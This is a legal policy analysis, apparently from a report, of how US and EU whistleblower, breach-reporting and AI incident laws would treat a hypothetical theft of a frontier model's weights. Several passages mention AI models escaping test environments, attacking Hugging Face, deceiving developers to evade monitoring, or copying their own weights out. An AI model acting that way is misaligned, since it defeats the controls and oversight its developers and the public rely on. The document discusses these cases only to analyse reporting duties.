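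The definition covers only the acquisition of AI technology. An intruder who steals customers' chats or plants doctored texts in the training data may not acquire any. The engineer could then rely on the definition of an AI violation, which includes any violation of federal law "related to or committed during" the development, deployment or use of AI. The text does not require that the employer committed the violation, so the intruder's own computer crime would probably qualify.

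An AI violation can also be "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security, even if no law is broken. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who realised, before the attack on Hugging Face, that OpenAI's model might escape its test environment, and told a government body. They say it is unclear whether current law would protect her. The bill would protect her if she reasonably believed that the danger was substantial and specific and that OpenAI was not dealing with it properly. Unlike California's SB 53, it would not require her to predict 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

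Some private-sector workers already have similar protection. Two federal statutes cover employees of government contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, according to National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* (2026). Employees of a provider that sells its models to the government may therefore have more rights than they realise. But the statutes do not list dangers to national security, which might be the engineer's main worry if a foreign state had stolen the weights.

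### Who could report, and to whom

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It sets no minimum size for the company or the model, and does not require the worker's job to involve managing risk. A data centre technician, whom SB 53 might exclude, would have the same protection as a security engineer.

She could take her report to any of the following:

- the Attorney General or the appropriate regulatory official
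- a regulatory or law enforcement agency
- any member or committee of Congress
- her supervisor, or someone else working for her employer who she reasonably believes can investigate or act.

It is uncertain whether an outside member of the company's board works for the employer in this sense. This matters in practice because both Aschenbrenner and Balesni say they took their concerns to board members.

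The bill does not require the engineer to report in confidence. A senator who heard about the theft could announce it, which may be the most likely way for the bill to make a hidden theft public. An employer could reasonably worry that a politician would also reveal technical secrets. The bill protects only "lawful" acts, and the immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act depends on confidentiality, so the engineer would still be wise to leave how the model works out of her report.

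### From a complaint to a court

An employee who suffers retaliation would first file a complaint with the Department of Labor. The bill uses the procedure from the whistleblower law for airline workers and the same burden of proof as SB 53. If the department has not made a final decision after 180 days, and the employee has not caused the delay in bad faith, she could sue in federal court and request a jury trial.

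The deadlines are harder to follow. An employee could not sue more than six years after the retaliation, or more than three years after she knew or should have known the relevant facts, and never after ten years. Read literally, this usually gives her three years, because employees usually know about a firing when it happens. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a set of proposed amendments, use the later of the two dates instead. The ten-year limit supports their reading, since it would otherwise never apply. She might lose her chance to sue much sooner, however, because the airline law gives workers 90 days to complain to the department and the bill sets no other period for that step.

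A whistleblower who won her case under the bill would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. Dodd-Frank also doubles lost pay, but only for people who have reported to the SEC. The bill offers no reward for information. Luskin explains in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that Congress typically offers rewards only when it passes overarching standards for an industry, which it has not done for AI.

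No contract or company policy could waive these rights, and an employer could not force a whistleblower into arbitration first. *Grassley Discusses AI Whistleblower Protection Act During A Starting Point Interview*, from Senator Grassley's office, cites restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements as a reason for the bill. Under the bill, OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements could not have taken away a former employee's right to go to Congress. But the bill would have done little for Kokotajlo, because refusing to sign such an agreement would not count as a report.

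### The test case under the bill

The engineer would have a strong claim because the theft itself gives her reasonable grounds to believe that security had lapsed. She would not have to show that the provider had misled investors, broken its safety framework or risked a catastrophe. It also would not matter whether management had a legal duty to disclose the theft.

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code probably already protects an engineer there who tells the FBI about a cyberattack. The federal bill would mainly help her by providing double back pay and by omitting section 1102.5's exception for trade secrets. Engineers in other states could gain more, because most state laws protect only reports of legal violations, as Sayidali and colleagues note.

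She would still have no protection if she told a journalist or an outside safety researcher. The provider would have no new duty to tell anyone about the theft, and the agency that received her report would have no duty to investigate it or publish anything. If the agency kept the matter confidential, the public would learn nothing from her report.

### The amendments proposed in July 2026

Gitau and colleagues wrote their amendments for the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports insiders at AI companies, and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, a think tank. They want the bill to pass and think it already meets most of the standards for a good whistleblower law. Their amendments fall into five groups.

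**Subject matter.** Gitau and colleagues would delete "failure to appropriately respond" from the bill, so that a worker could report a substantial and specific danger however the company had reacted. They argue that the current wording would let an employer defend itself by pointing to any response, even a cosmetic one. An employer could reply that AI companies routinely look for dangerous abilities in their models and often find them, so employees might go to the government about problems their colleagues were already fixing. The deletion still seems right, because courts could spend years deciding what counts as an appropriate response. But the existing wording may be less harmful than Gitau and colleagues suggest, since the worker needs only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate.

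Gitau and colleagues would also protect workers who help a colleague make a report, who refuse an order they reasonably believe to be illegal, or who report violations of state AI laws. The bill does not currently cover reports of state-law violations, such as an engineer's report that a provider had ignored its SB 53 safety framework. Employers could object that federal officials and courts would have to interpret each state's AI rules, and the researchers concede that this would complicate the law.

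Luskin wants the Act to also cover violations of a company's own safety protocols, such as the rushed testing of OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni that employees complained about in 2024. This would help where no legal standard exists, but it might lead companies to write vaguer protocols.

**Persons covered.** Outside evaluators often test a provider's models under a partnership, without being its employees or paid contractors. On a plain reading, the bill would not stop the provider from punishing them. Gitau and colleagues propose covering any person or organisation that an employer has given access, under a written agreement, to a non-public AI system or related safety information. They point to the early years of Sarbanes-Oxley, when the Department of Labor's narrow reading led to the dismissal of more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases. In many of those cases, the worker was employed by a private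 subsidiary.

Trade secrets are a serious objection. Evaluators see unreleased models, and a provider that gives them access voluntarily can stop doing so. If ending a partnership could lead to a lawsuit, a cautious provider might start fewer partnerships or show evaluators less. The wording could also cover business customers who try a model before its release. Congress could exclude them by limiting the protection to people who test or audit safety, but providers would still have reason to be cautious.

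**Penalties.** Under the bill as drafted, a company that retaliates would pay only what it owes the worker. Gitau and colleagues would add a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation for individuals and 1 percent of worldwide annual revenue for organisations. A company with revenue of $5 billion could owe $50 million for a single dismissal. They would also let courts impose up to one year in jail on individuals who knowingly and willfully retaliate, or up to five years if the worker had disclosed a substantial and specific danger.

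An employer could fairly call the longer sentence excessive. Much of the bill concerns such disclosures, so the "aggravated" offence could become the usual one. Managers might also become afraid to dismiss anyone who had ever filed a report, even when they had good reason to. Existing law already covers part of the gap, because retaliating against someone who gives law enforcement truthful information about a federal offence is a crime with a maximum sentence of ten years. That law would cover the engineer if she told the FBI about the theft, but Gitau and colleagues say it would not cover a report to Congress.

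**Remedies.** The bill provides double back pay but does not mention equity, and courts have not settled whether unvested shares count as back pay. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. If a court excluded equity, double pay for one lost year would be roughly $480,000 to $620,000, about what the engineer would have earned by keeping her job. With equity included, it would be about $1.1 million. An employer could object that shares in a private company are hard to value, and that doubling their value after a sharp price rise would give the worker a windfall.

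Four more changes would strengthen her position before she wins a case:

- If the employer punished her within 90 days of her report, the law would presume retaliation unless the employer rebutted it. California already has such a rule. Employers could object that someone who expects to be fired could file a report to protect herself.
- Withdrawing a worker's visa sponsorship because of her report would count as retaliation. She could stay and work for up to two years, renewable while her complaint was pending. The obvious objection is that this gives people a reason to file weak complaints, although she would need documentary evidence first.
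- Companies could not use contracts that discourage reporting, even if a court would refuse to enforce them. Employers might fear for their ordinary confidentiality agreements, but they could add a sentence setting out the right to report.
- A court could order temporary relief before the case ended, on reasonable cause to believe that the employer had retaliated. This could return a suspected leaker to an office full of trade secrets. A judge could reduce the risk by ordering the company to keep paying her without restoring her access.

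**Channels.** The last group would help the engineer most if she wanted to tell the public. It would protect public disclosure on conditions much like those in the EU Whistleblower Directive, except that she could go public after an internal report had failed, without first reporting to an authority. Gitau and colleagues acknowledge that allowing employees to go directly to the public would be unprecedented in the United States.

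They exclude classified information from this protection but not trade secrets, which a company cannot recover once a newspaper has printed them. A careless disclosure could also reveal to other attackers a weakness that the provider has not fixed. Congress could address both objections by protecting disclosure of the fact and date of a theft, but not of the model's design or the details of an unfixed weakness. The engineer would lose little, since the public does not need the design to understand that someone has stolen the model.

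### The bill in Congress

Senator Grassley introduced the bill with two other Republicans, Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley, and three Democrats, Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) shows that the bill was introduced on 15 May 2025 and referred to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Grassley's office reports in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support. In June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 1792* still listed the referral as the latest action.

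Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, before the recess. Any single lawmaker can block a bill under this procedure (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*). The attempt failed, and the bill was still pending on 5 November. Legal 500 does not name an objector or give a reason. The objection may have come from Grassley's own party, since *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month.

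The failure is poor evidence of how much support the bill has. A bill on data centres' energy costs also failed to get unanimous consent in the Senate that September, though the House had passed it by 417 votes to 3.

In the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsors H.R. 3460, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, cosponsors it. The two also wrote H.R. 8516, the American Leadership in AI Act of April 2026. It combines more than 20 earlier proposals, including support for AI whistleblowers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Its whistleblower provisions may draw on H.R. 3460, since the same two members wrote both bills. By 26 November, neither bill had reached markup, the committee session in which members amend a bill and vote on it.

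As of December 2026, the Act's best chance of passing is as part of a larger bill. In June, Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the end of November, House leaders of both parties were backing AI provisions for that bill, but these concerned chip exports. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte hoped for a December vote on a combined AI package. The package began as a draft called the Great American AI Act, which contained whistleblower protections, but it is unclear whether the combined bill would keep them.

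Bills that have not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire. Supporters would then have to reintroduce the Act, and it would return to committee even if its text were unchanged. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, so Grassley and Obernolte will be in the minority, and Lieu will join the House leadership.

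## Breach reporting under privacy, securities and cybersecurity law

Whistleblower laws do not require a provider to disclose a theft, but several other laws require companies to disclose some security incidents. These laws apply to any AI company that meets their conditions, even though they were not written for AI.

| Law | Trigger | Recipient and deadline | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
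| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Articles 33 and 34 | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk | The data protection authority, within 72 hours of becoming aware where feasible; the people affected, without undue delay, if the risk to them is high | Usually nothing |
| California Civil Code, section 1798.82 | An unauthorized person acquires certain kinds of unencrypted personal information | Affected Californians, within 30 days of discovery; also the state Attorney General, within 15 days of that notice, if more than 500 are affected | The Attorney General posts a sample of the notice online |
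| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | A cybersecurity incident that a listed company judges to be material | The SEC, within four business days of that judgement | Everything in the filing |
| US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), not yet in effect | A substantial cyber incident, or a ransom payment, at a covered company | The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, within 72 hours of reasonably believing the incident occurred, or 24 hours of paying | Anonymized summaries only |
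| EU NIS2 Directive, Article 23 | A significant incident at a covered company | The national cybersecurity authority: a warning within 24 hours, a fuller report within 72, and a final report a month later | Nothing, unless the authority decides otherwise |

### Personal data

The GDPR covers any information about an identifiable person, and it applies to American providers that offer their services to people in the EU. A breach can occur without an attacker, so the fault in Google's Vertex AI that sent some customers' responses to the wrong recipients could count as one if those responses contained personal data.

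European regulators consider a company aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. The company can report what it knows by the deadline and send the rest later. It must also keep a record of every personal data breach, including those too minor to report, and show it to regulators on request.

The company that decides why and how the data is used must report the breach. A supplier that only handles the data must tell that company without undue delay, and the 72 hours normally start when it does, so the report can be due long after the supplier detects the breach. Fireworks detected its second intrusion on 24 October 2026, and Notion began writing to its own customers on 9 November. A European customer that was legally responsible for personal data in the leaked chats, and first heard of the leak then, would have had until 12 November to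 report it, nineteen days after Fireworks detected the intrusion.

California's law covers only listed types of data, including a person's name together with, for example, a social security number, a bank account number with its access code, or medical information. The list also includes a username or email address with the password that opens the account. A stolen chat in which a named user discusses her diagnosis would probably qualify, while an equally intimate one about her divorce might not. The contact details that Cathedral obtained from Anthropic's systems are personal data under the GDPR, but California's law would not cover them on their own.

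Until 2026, California required companies to notify people of a data breach without unreasonable delay, but set no fixed deadline. The limit is now 30 days, though companies can take longer if the police need the delay, or if they have to work out the scope of the breach and restore their systems. Every other state also has a breach notification law, with its own deadlines and list of covered data.

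### Investors and the materiality test

Item 1.05 of Form 8-K is the only one of these rules that routinely requires public disclosure. Listed American companies use Form 8-K to announce important events between their regular reports. The SEC added Item 1.05, which covers cybersecurity incidents, in 2023, and most companies had to comply from 18 December that year. A company must describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the business. It can leave out technical details that would hamper its response.

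The four business days start when the company decides that the incident is material, which may be well after it discovers the incident. A provider that discovers a theft on Monday 1 March 2027 and decides on Wednesday 10 March that it is material must file by Tuesday 16 March. If the provider decides that the theft is not material, it does not have to file.

The SEC tries to prevent stalling by requiring the company to decide "without unreasonable delay". When it adopted the rule, it gave the example of a board committee deliberately postponing its meeting to delay the decision. It also said that a company may know enough to decide before its investigation is complete, particularly if intruders have reached what it considers its crown jewels. For the provider of a leading model, these surely include the model's weights.

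Under the Supreme Court's definition, information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Court added that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and the size of its effect. A one-in-ten chance of losing $10 billion in sales may therefore matter more to investors than a certain loss of $500 million. The SEC also counts harm that is hard to measure in dollars, such as damage to a company's reputation or competitiveness.

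A company can postpone the filing only if the US Attorney General tells the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The risk has to come from the disclosure itself. Even a very dangerous theft by a foreign state would not justify a delay unless announcing it made matters worse, for instance by revealing that investigators were watching the intruder.

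The first delay can last up to 30 days, and the Attorney General can add another 30. In extraordinary circumstances, the Attorney General can add a final 60 days, but only for national security. The provider in the example could then wait until 14 July. Any longer delay would need an order from the SEC.

The phone company AT&T used this procedure in 2024. It learned in April that hackers claimed to have copied its customers' call records, and the Justice Department approved delays in May and June. AT&T filed its 8-K on 12 July, 84 days after it heard of the claim. A company normally sends its request through the FBI, so it cannot get a delay without telling law enforcement about the attack.

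### Critical infrastructure and essential services

Congress passed CIRCIA in 2022 so that the government would learn of attacks on companies that run essential systems. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which had to write the detailed rule, published a proposal in April 2024. It missed the statutory deadline of October 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that CISA sent a final rule to the White House on 1 October 2026 and that it was still under review on 11 November. The final text is not public. The National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) predicts that the rule will take effect in early 2027.

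Until then, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA, though providers can do so voluntarily. Some providers may have a separate duty because of military work. Cleared defence contractors must report cyber incidents to the Department of War within 72 hours, according to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*.

The proposed rule would probably cover the leading providers. It would apply to companies in 16 sectors, including information technology, that are too large to count as small businesses. CISA estimated that it would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). Even a small provider could be covered if it knowingly supplied software or services to the federal government. But companies and members of Congress complained that the proposal was too broad, and CISA may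 have narrowed it.

Reports under CIRCIA would stay largely confidential. The Act exempts them from freedom of information requests and directs CISA to publish only aggregated, anonymized findings. Confidentiality may encourage companies to report candidly, and it lets CISA warn other targets without naming the victim. But a company's customers could remain unaware of an attack that the government had known about for months.

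NIS2 is the EU's main cybersecurity law for essential and important services. Member states had to turn it into national law by October 2024, and many, including France and Ireland, missed the deadline. Its lists of covered businesses include cloud services, data centres, online marketplaces and search engines, but have no entry for AI model developers.

A provider could still be covered because of how it sells its models. NIS2 defines a cloud service as remote, on-demand access to a scalable pool of shared computing resources, and its recitals include software that customers use over the internet. A model that customers access through the provider's servers fits that description fairly well. The definition would be much harder to apply to a company that only trained models and published the weights for others to run.

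The national authority may inform the public about an incident, or order the company to do so, if that would help contain the incident or is otherwise in the public interest. It must consult the company first. Covered companies must also tell their customers, where appropriate, about significant incidents likely to disrupt the service.

### The stolen weights under each law

Privacy law protects people whose data a company holds, securities law protects investors, and cybersecurity law protects those who depend on a service. In the test case, the theft of an unreleased model mainly endangers people outside these groups. Whether the provider must tell anyone therefore depends on whether the theft also affects one of the protected groups.

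**GDPR.** The intruders took no customer data, but a model can memorise parts of its training text, including names and phone numbers. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said in a December 2024 opinion that a model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it is insignificant. Regulators have to judge this model by model. The Hamburg data protection authority had argued a few months earlier that large language models do not store personal data.

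On the Board's view, the theft of some models would be a personal data breach. The provider would not have to report the breach if it was unlikely to put the people concerned at risk, perhaps because the text the model had memorised was already on public websites. But the provider would have to record the breach, so a regulator who later asked for the records might learn of the theft.

California's breach law does not list model weights as protected information, and the intruders took nothing else. The provider would almost certainly not have to notify anyone under it.

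A private provider would have no duty to report the theft of a model under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K. A listed one would have to decide whether the theft was material, and the executives deciding might be the same people who wanted to keep it quiet. They could argue that the company still had its copy of the model, had lost no customers, and might never have to compete with the thief. The argument for disclosure is that investors value such a company largely for its lead over its rivals, and the theft could end that lead. This seems the stronger argument if the model was meant to be the next flagship, but it is weaker if the model was one of many experiments.

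The theft fits the proposed rule under CIRCIA well, because a substantial loss of confidentiality is enough to trigger reporting, even without harm to customers. If the final rule keeps this trigger and covers the provider, the provider would have to report the theft to CISA within 72 hours. As of December 2026, it has no such duty.

**NIS2.** A 2024 EU regulation defines significant incidents for cloud companies and several other digital businesses. One test is whether the incident has caused, or could cause, the theft of the company's trade secrets. If the provider counts as a cloud company, the engineer in Paris would have good reason to think the provider must report the stolen weights. The provider could reply that NIS2 covers incidents affecting its services, and that an unreleased model on a research network is not part of any service. Courts have not settled this question.

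NIS2 may already require a report, and CIRCIA may soon, but neither report would normally be made public. Only Item 1.05 would guarantee publication, and only if the company was listed and judged the theft to be material.

On the public facts, the 2023 OpenAI breach probably fell outside all five laws, so the executives' silence did not violate them. The intruder took details of the company's technology from a staff forum but, according to executives, no customer data, so the privacy laws largely did not apply. OpenAI was private, and the SEC had not yet adopted Item 1.05. No CIRCIA rule was in effect, and member states still had more than a year to put NIS2 into national law. The same breach today might require a report under NIS2, because the design of an unreleased AI system can be a trade secret.

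OpenAI responded differently when users' data was exposed in the same period. On 20 March 2023, a software fault showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations and may have exposed payment details of 1.2 percent of the subscribers active during a nine-hour window. The company published an explanation four days later, though it had less choice in this case because users had already seen the titles.

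### When a provider lists its shares

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC, a document companies must file before selling shares to the public. The public version, called an S-1, appeared in late October and had 335 pages, 93 of them listing risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. Anthropic had sold them at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). OpenAI remains private, so Item 1.05 does not apply to it.

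An offering pressures a company to disclose even before Item 1.05 applies. Investors can sue over a registration statement that omits something material, usually without proving intent to deceive. In its S-1, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed the first stage of training a new model by more than a month to strengthen its safeguards against the theft of weights and intellectual property, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. It warned that such pauses could cost it revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

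That warning would make it harder for Anthropic to call an actual theft immaterial. If investors needed to know about a month's delay to prevent a theft, they would presumably want to know that one had succeeded. But losing even a very dangerous model could have little effect on the accounts of a company this large, which would support calling the theft immaterial. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, so a stolen model that had cost $500 million to train would represent about 3 percent of one quarter's sales.

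The S-1 also contains general warnings that foreign states or insiders could gain access to Anthropic's models and users' data, and that spies could apply for jobs under false identities, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Such warnings reveal little about past attacks, but they can become misleading if a company that has already suffered an attack describes one as only a possibility.

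In 2018 Google found that a fault in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' data, and it said nothing publicly for months. Meanwhile, its parent company, Alphabet, told investors in quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that shareholders could sue over those reports, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million to settle the case.

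Executives' public remarks about security also carry more legal risk after a listing. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was delaying the training of its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He added that no specific security incident or concern had prompted the decision. If a company knowingly made a false statement of this kind to hide a theft, shareholders who lost money could sue for fraud.

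The whistleblower section of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has covered Anthropic's employees since 19 November, because they now work for a listed company. An engineer who reasonably believed that management was hiding a material theft could tell the SEC that the company had broken an SEC rule, Item 1.05, without having to show that anyone had lied to investors.

The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic's staff, apart from the founders, could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings from the first day of trading. An engineer who sold shares while she knew about a material theft that had not been made public would risk a charge of insider trading. She might therefore have to wait to sell until her employer disclosed the theft or it was no longer material.

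Shareholders have limited power over executives who keep a theft secret. At Anthropic, the seven co-founders hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the vote, and a trust elects four of the seven directors, so public investors cannot outvote them. Investors can respond by selling their shares or suing, but only after they learn of the theft.

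## Incident reporting laws written for AI developers

A stolen model mainly endangers people who are neither the provider's users nor its shareholders. With such people in mind, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to an authority. Whether the provider in the test case would have to report anything depends on how each law defines an incident.

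### California's SB 53

SB 53 requires every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, the agency that coordinates California's response to disasters. The California Legislature defined four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or takes a copy, in a way "that results in death or bodily injury".
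2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, "causing death or bodily injury".
4. A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get round its controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

The theft in the test case would fit the first kind if it had caused death or injury. Nobody has died or been injured, so the provider has nothing to report.

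The other three kinds of incident don't cover the theft. A catastrophic risk has to cause harm through something the model does, such as carrying out a cyberattack by itself, but here people stole the model. The company's lost market value isn't property damage under SB 53, which excludes loss of equity value. The third kind covers loss of control, and the provider has arguably lost control of the stolen copy, but that kind also requires an injury.

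The fourth kind does not. As a result, a developer would probably have to report that a model had deceived it and copied its own weights to an outside server, but would not have to report that human thieves had taken the same weights.

A developer normally has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But the 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents, so a theft that threatens lives but has not harmed anyone does not trigger it.

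If the thieves later use the model and someone dies, the developer would have to report the incident within 15 days of discovering it. But the developer might never discover it, because the thieves would be running their copy on their own machines, where the developer can't monitor it, and investigators might not know which model they had used.

The injury condition fits poorly with the law's purpose. In its findings, the Legislature wrote that timely reporting keeps authorities "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". A theft of model weights is such a risk from the start, and authorities can do the most about it before anyone uses the model. The best argument for the condition is that it spares the state trivial reports, such as one about an employee who opened the wrong folder. Requiring that the incident be serious would also exclude those reports, without delaying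 the others until someone is injured.

The report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and it must indicate whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. The developer can amend it later. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office only has to review the developers' reports.

California's public records law does not apply to these reports, so journalists have no right to see them. The Legislature reasoned that the reports could contain information that threatens public safety or compromises the response to an incident. The office, like the Attorney General, can share a report with other parts of the state and federal governments after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security.

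From 2027 the office must also send the Legislature and the Governor an anonymized yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, which leaves out much the same information as the Attorney General's summary of employees' reports. There are so few frontier developers that even an anonymous mention of stolen weights would be big news. But the summary will not mention a theft that injured nobody, because the office will have no report of it.

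Under SB 53, a large frontier developer that fails to report an incident risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million, which only the Attorney General can seek. The law sets no penalty for smaller frontier developers, although they have the same duty to report.

The state also has no systematic way of checking whether companies comply. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. Since the incident reports are secret, journalists can't easily find out that one is missing, so much of the enforcement depends on employees reporting violations.

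SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and penalizes those that don't follow the framework they publish. A developer that promised in its framework to report any theft of model weights could therefore be liable for hiding one, but the law does not require this promise.

### The AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay, and to national authorities where appropriate. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A separate article covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but the EU has postponed the rules for those systems.

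A serious incident directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition does not mention model theft. An engineer could argue that theft seriously harms the provider's property, but the provider still has its own copy of the model.

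The Code of Practice goes further. The Commission published this voluntary document in July 2025 to show providers how they can comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories promise to send the AI Office a first report within:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the copying of a model's weights by intruders or by the model itself
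- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a violation of fundamental rights.

The time limit starts when the provider learns that its model was involved. The provider must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that. The reports should cover the chain of events and the root cause, so the AI Office would learn much more than California would from a short statement.

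A signatory that discovered the theft on Monday 1 March 2027 would have to report it by Saturday 6 March. It could object that the Act's own definition does not mention theft, or that the Act exempts development work on a model before its release. The second objection is weaker under the Code, because the Code covers incidents over a model's whole lifecycle.

Breaking a commitment in the Code is not in itself an offence, so to fine a provider the Commission would have to show that the provider had violated the Act. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with revenue of $5 billion could be fined up to $150 million. A provider that had signed the Code and then hidden the kind of breach the Code describes would find it hard to persuade the AI Office that it had complied with the Act in some other way.

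The public would probably hear nothing about a reported incident. The Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. The Code asks signatories to publish summaries of their safety documents where necessary, but it does not ask them to publish their incident reports.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it, which they did in early 2026. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, places this deadline at the short end of the range. The reports will go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which has received cyberattack reports from banks and insurers under the same deadline since 2017.

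The version that lawmakers first passed in June 2025 would have fitted the test case better. It made the theft of a model's weights reportable if the theft provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. The engineer could have argued that the theft of a model with dangerous abilities provided such evidence.

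New York's amended law follows SB 53's definitions closely, so a theft now appears to be reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury. The earlier wording also covered thefts that injured no one. The reporting deadline is still much shorter than California's. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois passed its law, SB 315, in 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of a federal bill (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists SB 315 with SB 53 and the RAISE Act as a closely related safety statute. As in California, the result in the test case would depend on whether the law's definition includes the injury condition. If it does, the provider can stay silent.

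The table shows how the four laws apply to the test case and to a version in which someone later dies because of the stolen model.

| Law | Who must be told of the theft | How soon | Who must be told after a death | Would the public ever know? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Nobody | No deadline | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | Only after an injury, and then perhaps from an anonymized yearly summary |
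| EU AI Act, provider that signed the Code | AI Office | 5 days | AI Office, within 10 days | Probably not |
| EU AI Act, provider that did not sign | Probably nobody | No deadline | AI Office, without undue delay | Probably not |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Probably nobody | No deadline | New office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | At most from an annual report |
| Illinois SB 315 | State authorities, if the law has no injury condition | Unclear | State authorities | Unclear |

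### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI said its models had attacked Hugging Face. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) takes most of its definition of a critical safety incident from SB 53 but drops the injury condition. Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, their modification or theft, and loss of control of a model would all count even if nobody was harmed.

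A developer would have to report an incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that it had occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer would also have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering it.

The provider in the test case would therefore have to report by Thursday 4 March if it discovered the theft on 1 March. Its best objection would be that its model is unreleased and the bill covers only models "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". A model that staff already use for the company's work would probably still be covered, especially since other parts of the bill regulate internal use. The objection would be stronger if the model had only just finished training.

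The bill's penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. OpenAI kept quiet about its 2023 breach for at least 431 days. A provider that hid a theft for that long could owe more than $400 million. Unlike SB 53, the bill would apply this penalty to every frontier developer.

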